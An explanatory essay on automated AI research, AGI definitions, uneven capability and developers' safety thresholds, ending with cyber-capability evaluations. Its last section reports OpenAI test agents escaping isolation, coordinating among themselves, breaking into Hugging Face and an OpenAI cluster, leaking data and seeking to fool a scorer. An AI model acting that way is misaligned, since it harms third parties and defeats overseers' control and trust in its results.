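# Automated AI research and the difference between narrow and general AI capability

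## Narrow, general and uneven capability

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do scientific and engineering work that people previously did to improve AI, from developing ideas and writing code to running experiments and training models. The automation can be slight, as when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, or complete, with no person involved at any stage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, whether or not anyone uses it to build more AI.

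An AI system could in principle be very good at AI research and poor at much else. Discussions of AI risk often treat the arrival of automated AI research and the arrival of general AI capability as one event, which therefore needs an argument. The distinction matters for safety because a system that was good at AI research would produce more capable AI, whatever else it could do.

### Four properties that people run together

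When people call an AI system powerful, they may mean that it performs well at some task, usually compared with people who do the same task. Or they may be referring to its generality (the range of tasks over which it performs at that level), its autonomy (how far and how long it works without a person), or its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do).

An AI system can be high in performance or autonomy and low in generality, or the reverse. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that a fully self-driving car would still be narrow AI, with high performance and autonomy but almost no generality. The chatbots of 2023 were roughly the opposite, since they could talk about nearly anything but mostly answered one request at a time.

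Autonomy also depends partly on design choices. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool under a person's full control, to AI as an agent that works alone. Designers can choose a lower level than a system's abilities would allow, so people may let it work unaided for less time than it could.

Propensities need separate tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, leaves them out of its measure of cognitive ability, which therefore misses, for example, a system's willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values. Two systems with the same test scores might behave quite differently when a task offers a shortcut that the user would not want. The order in which a system acquires abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires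 strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

### How researchers define AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter requires autonomy, sets the bar above human performance, and counts only work with a market value, so a system could meet Legg's definition but fail the charter's on any of these grounds.

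Morris and colleagues went through nine such definitions and concluded that performance and generality should be separate axes. They also argued that a definition should concern what a system can do (how it does it, and whether it is conscious, are other questions) and that demonstrated ability should be enough, without deployment in the economy. Their grid, with examples as they stood in 2023, looks like this:

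| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
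| Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

From the Competent level up, AI systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's programming is judged against that of programmers rather than the median adult, who cannot program. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, while physical tasks are optional. Morris and colleagues think that the Competent level of general AI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter better fits the Virtuoso level.

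The grid comes with no list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, beyond guessing that it is very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. Morris and colleagues also say that one can show a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. This is in some tension with requiring success on only "most" tasks because, read strictly, it lets a few failures outweigh that success.

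*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify which tasks matter by borrowing from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, the storage of new long-term memories, the retrieval of old ones, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

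The score covers general cognitive abilities and deliberately leaves out specialised know-how of economic value, so it does not measure skill at AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people. They say that strategically important kinds of AI like this one may arrive before or after AGI.

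Judgments about whether GPT-4 was AGI differ mostly because people define AGI differently, with little disagreement about what the model could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, were already AGI, because generality is the essential property and the models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were general, but objected that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They put ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI. Under the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 was about a quarter of the way to AGI.

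### Uneven capability

Uneven capability, which many writers call jaggedness, means that one system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It is the feature of these systems that matters most for the question of narrow and general AI, and a single total hides it. GPT-5's 57% is an average of very different scores, including full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 70% in reasoning, 40% in vision and 0% in storing new memories. The memory tests involve ordinary tasks, such as recalling what a conversation was about the day before.

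How much a weakness should cost is a choice built into the arithmetic. If $x_i$ is the share of available marks that a system gets in domain $i$, one can combine the ten domains with a power mean:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ the formula gives the plain average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With $p = 0.5$ low scores count for more, and its total drops to about 49%. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, so GPT-5's single zero makes its total zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models across a range of such exponents. It defines general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so excellence in one should not make up for absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory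 would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. Developers compensate for missing memory with very long context windows (the context window is the text a model can take in at once), and for unreliable recall with search tools. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. That may be too harsh where a workaround works, which has to be checked for each task.

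Language models are uneven partly because of how companies train them. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text on every subject, which gives it broad ability. They then train it further on chosen kinds of tasks, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. The resulting model can do many things but is much stronger in the areas where developers focused their effort. "Narrow" is the wrong word for such a model, because it can also draft a letter or explain a tax form, and "general" doesn't convey how strong it is in its best areas. For these systems, it is more useful to apply the word "narrow" to a capability. A narrow capability is high performance in one or a few domains, whatever the system can do elsewhere.

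Generality then becomes a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it in five levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as based on the breadth of tasks that an agent masters. *Defining AI Agents* also reports their criticism that the grid of Morris and colleagues offers only two values, "narrow" and "general". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and uses a continuous measure. It treats AI progress as a rise in a hypothetical score, devised by Legg and Marcus Hutter, for expected performance over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. A large gain in one domain barely changes an average over so many tasks, so a model could become an outstanding AI researcher with little effect on its score.

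The unevenness changes as models improve. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. According to the article, the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

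### Three cases

The chess engine Stockfish beats every human player and can do nothing else. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is in the same cell of the grid because Morris and colleagues judge it better at this task than the world's top scientists. A chess engine would score close to zero on the psychological test battery because it cannot read the questions. Neither system is an AGI under any definition in use, and both show that a system can reach the top of the performance scale without breadth.

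GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. It was also very strong at code, and OpenAI stated that Sol had autonomously carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, as the newsletter writer Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error, but people can solve all of the games. Under the strict rule in "Levels of AGI", a failure of this kind is enough to keep Sol from ranking as Competent AGI, however well it does in mathematics.

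Part of that failure came from the test set-up, because the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI claims a tripling in its own title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if the company did not develop them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. Even the higher score was far below what people achieve.

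The same issue arose again in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, each from a different harness (the software that determines which tools a model can use and what it retains between steps). In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected, and its best score was 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories, its best score was 99.9%. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with the reasoning setting at "none".

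Many reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects those reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

The appropriate score for Astra depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and values that harness for allowing consistent comparison across companies, though it will publish both kinds of result from now on. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For questions about harm, or about how much research a system can do, the whole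 system seems the better unit because it is what people run, and TNW notes that any developer can use the features in the adapter. The lower score better reflects what the model can do with little help.

Neither score settled whether Astra is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well by that standard on ARC Prize's own games, needing fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite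 goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims for language models, similarly wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the robustness of the new ability is unknown and that he expected the best performance in domains where answers can be verified. Other tests from the launch period fit an uneven profile. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose figures TNW reports, gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor on an index that the firm has since rebuilt. Astra invented facts at a much lower rate but did worse in banking support and scientific programming.

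## What counts as automating AI research

A model with uneven abilities, such as Astra, could do most of a company's AI research or very little of it, depending on which parts of the work count. Judging how much of its research a company has automated requires a list of the steps and a way to tell how many still need a person.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if the hardest problems came late in its training. The first step is choosing this idea over others. They then design an experiment, perhaps training two small models on the same problems with the same amount of computation, one in random order and the other from easy to hard. They write the code, launch the training runs and watch for crashes. When the runs finish, they compare the two models on a test and decide whether to try a larger model, change the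 idea or drop it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has published a more formal list of six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Decide" covers the first and last steps of the example, as well as dividing resources between projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the list to classify the work of the company's coding agents.

A program can check some of these steps much more easily than others. It can check whether code runs and passes its tests, whether a training run has crashed, and how a model scored on a benchmark. Developers can therefore train models on this kind of work as they do on mathematics. These checks are still incomplete, because code can pass every test and yet leak benchmark questions into the training data, which inflates the score.

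Analysis is harder to check. A program can repeat the two runs with different random starting points and calculate whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. It can't easily establish that the order of the problems caused the gap, or that the gain would persist in a model a thousand times larger. The choice of question can hardly be checked at all. The team may wait weeks to learn whether its idea worked, and nobody learns how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

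Measurements of AI research skill favour the checkable steps for the same reason. When OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, it counted only those for which it could find a definite outcome. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from the testing organisation METR, has a similar limit. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* describes the benchmark's problems as easily checkable and self-contained, and quotes METR's Charles Foster on the "big gap" between the benchmark and what real AI research would take.

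Agent use inside OpenAI fits this pattern. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every phase of research, but high-level planning remained a very small share of it. This may be partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program.

Sources disagree about how much the unchecked steps matter. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, describes AI research as work such as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and treats a great deal of this as reducible to software engineering. On that view, a very good programmer can already do most of an AI researcher's job. This seems right about how researchers spend their time, but time spent is a poor guide to importance, because all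 the code a team writes to answer a badly chosen question is wasted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, treats coding and research judgement (often called research taste) as separate skills. In the model, automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, while automating research judgement makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

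### People, computing power and data

AI research requires people's time, computing power and data. Automating it replaces people's time with computing power, which companies also need to test ideas and train new models. Every chip that runs an automated researcher could have run an experiment instead. A company that automated all its researchers without buying more chips would have many more ideas than it could test.

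The effect of data is less clear. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues, according to Transformer, that AI systems will need real-world data, which reasoning can't replace and which takes time to collect. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, doubts that this will hold AI research back much, because AI companies themselves produce the most relevant data, namely examples of people doing AI research. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, but one of them, Eli, lists data bottlenecks among his reasons for expecting the milestones later than the model predicts.

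### Degrees of automation

The lowest degree of automation is assistance. A person does the research, and an AI system completes lines of code, explains error messages or summarises papers. The person sees each contribution before using it.

With delegated tasks, a person hands over a whole piece of work and reviews the result. OpenAI's milestone for this kind of work is the "automated research intern", which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has such a system, based on its own measurements. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the six months before OpenAI's report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

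The next milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work". (An AGI project is a company or group trying to build AGI.) In its hypothetical test, the system replaces all the human coders at a present-day company and uses no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The system qualifies if the company then moves as fast as it would with human coders working without AI.

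This test measures whether a system can replace people. A system that only just passed would, on its own, match the pace the company would have had with unaided people. Any gain in speed would come from people working alongside the system, or from later and better versions. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was much more demanding. It required a system to match a company in which every coder was as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and came in 30 copies.

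The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". It must qualify as an automated coder and also have research judgement. Despite the name, its judgement only has to match that of a present-day company's top researcher, though it must do so across the work of the entire research staff. It gets 1% of the company's computing power for choosing and interpreting experiments. The automated coder gets a larger share of computing power for coding because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on those tasks.

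OpenAI's goal beyond the intern is an "automated AI researcher", which it describes as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), "enabling iterative improvements". According to Fortune (2026), the system could also set its own research questions, which goes well beyond an intern's role. But OpenAI does not name a person or staff whose work the system must equal, so it could announce success with a system well short of the superhuman AI researcher.

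The fullest form of automation is a closed loop without people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, distinguishes two terms in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, whatever its extent, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of the process by which AI research produces more capable AI, "whereby no human intervention is needed". At the time of the primer, AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

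The word "needed" allows for a company that could remove its people from the research but chooses to keep them. If managers still approve each large training run, the research isn't running without people, even if it could. A company might likewise have a superhuman AI researcher without letting it work alone. No AI developer has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

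None of these degrees includes skill outside AI research. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for that, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, such a system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The group also defines a level of research skill far beyond the best person, the "superintelligent AI researcher". If $s$ is a researcher's skill in standard deviations from the median of the company's researchers, the condition is

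$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. Even this extreme condition applies only to AI research. The forecasters' model converts research skill into general ability, but they call the conversion very rough.

### The thresholds in developers' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of AI capability, some of which concern AI research. The companies set those thresholds at quite different levels.

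Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, sets its threshold for AI research at the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). The previous year's version also had a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Readers pointed out that the 2026 phrase could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained this ambiguity when it released version 3.1 with a clearer definition. The company says the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings differ substantially. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from growth in computing power, and the two contributions add together. Doubling the researchers' contribution then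 raises the total rate from 1 to 1.5. To double the total while computing power grows as before, the researchers' contribution would have to triple.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a full generation of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks per generation as an example of such a pace.

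Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

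| Threshold | Condition | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year | change in speed |
| OpenAI, High | as useful as an added research engineer for every researcher | an added job |
| OpenAI, Critical | superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | skill, or change in speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | progress substantially faster than historical rates | change in speed |
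| Google DeepMind, automation | all the work of a research team at similar cost | a replaced job |

Tests of speed are the most closely related to the fear that AI might improve too fast for anyone to keep it safe. But a company can confirm a change in speed only after some of the fast progress has happened, and it then has to work out how much was due to AI and how much to extra chips or staff. OpenAI's framework labels its speed condition a lagging indicator and its skill condition a leading one. A company can test a model's skill before putting it to work, although the available tests tend to focus on the checkable steps.

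Tests that refer to a job have a different weakness because the job changes as AI improves. An entry-level researcher in 2026 spends much of the day directing agents, so it becomes unclear whose work the model has to replace. OpenAI avoids this problem for its High level by fixing the comparison at 2024, but someone then has to estimate how productive today's researchers would be with 2024 tools.

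None of these thresholds requires AGI. A model could cross any of them without being able to practise law, diagnose an illness or pass the memory tests on which GPT-5 scored zero, as long as the research didn't require those abilities.

### Hard cases

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson raises the problem of distinguishing routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The definitions classify some existing or easily imagined cases differently.

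Automated architecture search is an old example. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network. A search program generates many architectures, trains a small network with each, scores the results and uses the best as the starting point for the next round. It may run for days without human involvement, and it produces better AI. But people chose the question, the range of designs and the scoring method, and the program doesn't get better at searching as it runs.

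*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes recursive self-improvement as turning gains in an AI system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet this definition, so architecture search is a narrow kind of automated AI research but is not recursive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced in May 2025, is harder to classify. According to Transformer, it improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. Its results therefore feed back into its own models, although people still decide which algorithms it works on.

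Wen's definition and AISI's can also conflict. A pipeline that trained new models without people would be fully automated, but its capacity to improve would not grow if those models never became better at research. An ordinary company whose models each help people build the next one somewhat faster has a growing capacity to improve, but it still needs its people. Wen finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. Existing studies have not shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

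Now consider a system that writes all of a company's code while people choose the experiments. It is an automated coder by definition, and a superhuman AI researcher under no reading. It also does more than OpenAI's High level requires, at least if its code is as good as an engineer's. Whether it crosses a threshold of speed depends on how much of the work was coding in the first place. If coding takes up a share $f$ of a project's time and the system does it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

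$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With $f = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, the project runs about 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way, but faster coding might lead them to try experiments that used to be too laborious. Those experiments would still need computing power and someone to choose them. OpenAI likewise expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

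The hardest case is a system that applies known methods well but never finds a new one. Much of the work at an AI company applies known methods. To teach a model a new skill, people collect examples, build practice tasks with automatic checks, run a standard training procedure and fix whatever goes wrong. Frontier researchers look for a better procedure or an idea that makes the old one unnecessary, which may require skills or theories that nobody has yet.

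There is an argument that routine research is the more important milestone. Current models don't master difficult new skills on their own, so people have to train each skill into them. Routine research is a mostly fixed set of skills, so people could use today's methods to train a model to do it. That model could train further skills into its successor, which could do the same for the next. The series might eventually reach AGI, and with it the ability to do frontier research, even if no single model could learn a hard skill unaided and people made no further breakthroughs. On this argument, an AI that could do frontier research from the start would already have to be close to AGI, so its arrival would be a sign of AGI rather than a step towards it.

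The argument is weakest in assuming that known methods can keep teaching new skills. If each skill needs practice tasks with a reliable check, successive systems may get very good at tasks a program can grade but stall on research judgement, which frontier research needs most. The argument also assumes that separately trained skills will combine into something broader.

Whether such a system counts as automating AI research depends on which milestone or threshold is used. It could qualify as an automated coder, but not as a superhuman AI researcher, because it lacks the judgement. It would meet AISI's definition of recursive self-improvement if successive models kept getting more capable without needing people, even if the methods were unoriginal. Anthropic's threshold depends only on whether progress speeds up enough. Google DeepMind's automation level refers to "any team", which can be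 read in two ways. A system that could replace one team doing routine training would reach this level if the phrase means a single team, but not if it means every team, including those that look for new methods.

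## How a system that is not general can cause serious harm

That a model could cross the companies' thresholds for AI research without being an AGI is a special case of a more general argument about harm, which has three premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a system must be capable enough in some domain where severe harm is possible.
2. It must also have access to something that matters, such as a computer network or a person who will act on its output, and the safeguards around it must be too weak to prevent the harm.
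3. A system can meet both conditions without being competent at anything else.

The conclusion is that breadth is not a necessary condition for serious harm.

The argument as it stands has a gap: capability and access may both be necessary, but serious harm could also require something that only a broad system can provide. The conclusion follows only if capability in one domain, access and weak safeguards are together enough to cause serious harm when someone intends it or the system pursues its task in a harmful way. Most objections propose a missing requirement, such as a skilled user or a way to carry out laboratory work.

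A system that is not general can still be broad. Unlike Stockfish, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are broad language models, and without that breadth they might not have their exceptional narrow capabilities. To attack a network, for example, a model has to read documentation, write code and keep track of a plan. Evidence from such models can therefore show that harm doesn't require AGI, but not that it requires no breadth.

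### A drug-discovery model

The clearest example of a truly narrow system comes from drug discovery a few years ago. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked a drug developer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company had never considered the question. To prepare, they took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. Within hours it generated 40,000 candidates, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

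The software worked only on molecules, so the case supports the premise that a system can have a dangerous capability without being competent in other areas. How dangerous this capability was is less certain, because nobody made any of the molecules and their toxicity was only predicted. A later review of cancer drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, reasonably concludes that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such a tool and how productive the search then is, but established nothing about the toxicity of particular molecules.

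It is also unclear whether new designs would help an attacker. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to Urbina's paper, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of new designs unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good point about chemical weapons, since an attacker's main difficulties are making and using the substance. Urbina and his colleagues worried more about access, because they thought few checks would stop someone from ordering a toxic compound from a commercial supplier.

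Specialised models for biology raise the same issue today. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a class of models that learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, instead of ordinary text. Their predictions replace some laboratory trial and error. A model that helps design a treatment can also help someone with a harmful aim. As with the toxic-molecule software, people still have to do the physical work.

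### Attacks on computer networks

Computer security is a better test of the argument because a system that breaks into a network has already done harm, and nobody has to build anything afterwards.

AISI has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

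By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and a trend for shorter, self-contained security tasks. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both new models beat that trend. However, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use these tasks to find the model's limits.

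The simulations were easier than most real targets. AISI told the models to attack and gave them a foothold inside the network. Nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI's rating of Astra concerns harder targets. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

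- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Neither condition involves any ability outside computer security. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by security experts, it also produced working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

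This is stronger evidence than a simulation without defenders, but OpenAI made the rating itself, and hardened software differs from an organisation whose staff watch for intruders and respond.

### Access and safeguards

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This counts against the view that capability alone is enough to cause serious harm. The argument also requires access and weak safeguards, so it is compatible with a launch that leads to no catastrophe. But we would equally expect such a launch if the benchmarks exaggerated the danger, so it can't settle the matter.

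Developers control much of the access to these systems. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also relies on automatic filters and on monitoring users.

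Developers can't restrict access to a model once people can run it on their own machines. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders well under a year to prepare before open models catch up.

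### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AISI and OpenAI had instructed their models to attack something, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult security problems, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, shared what they had learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

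An internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had struggled with ARC-AGI-3's simple games, played a smaller part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The agents worked for days without human direction. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. For about a week, OpenAI didn't know what they had done. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, it found evidence that its agents were responsible.

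The agents' judgement was much worse than their technical skill. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym problem, but they believed an automatic scorer would check whether they had found it in the intended way. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, then dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO", even though that agent had no authority to approve the attack. Some agents did refuse to take part.

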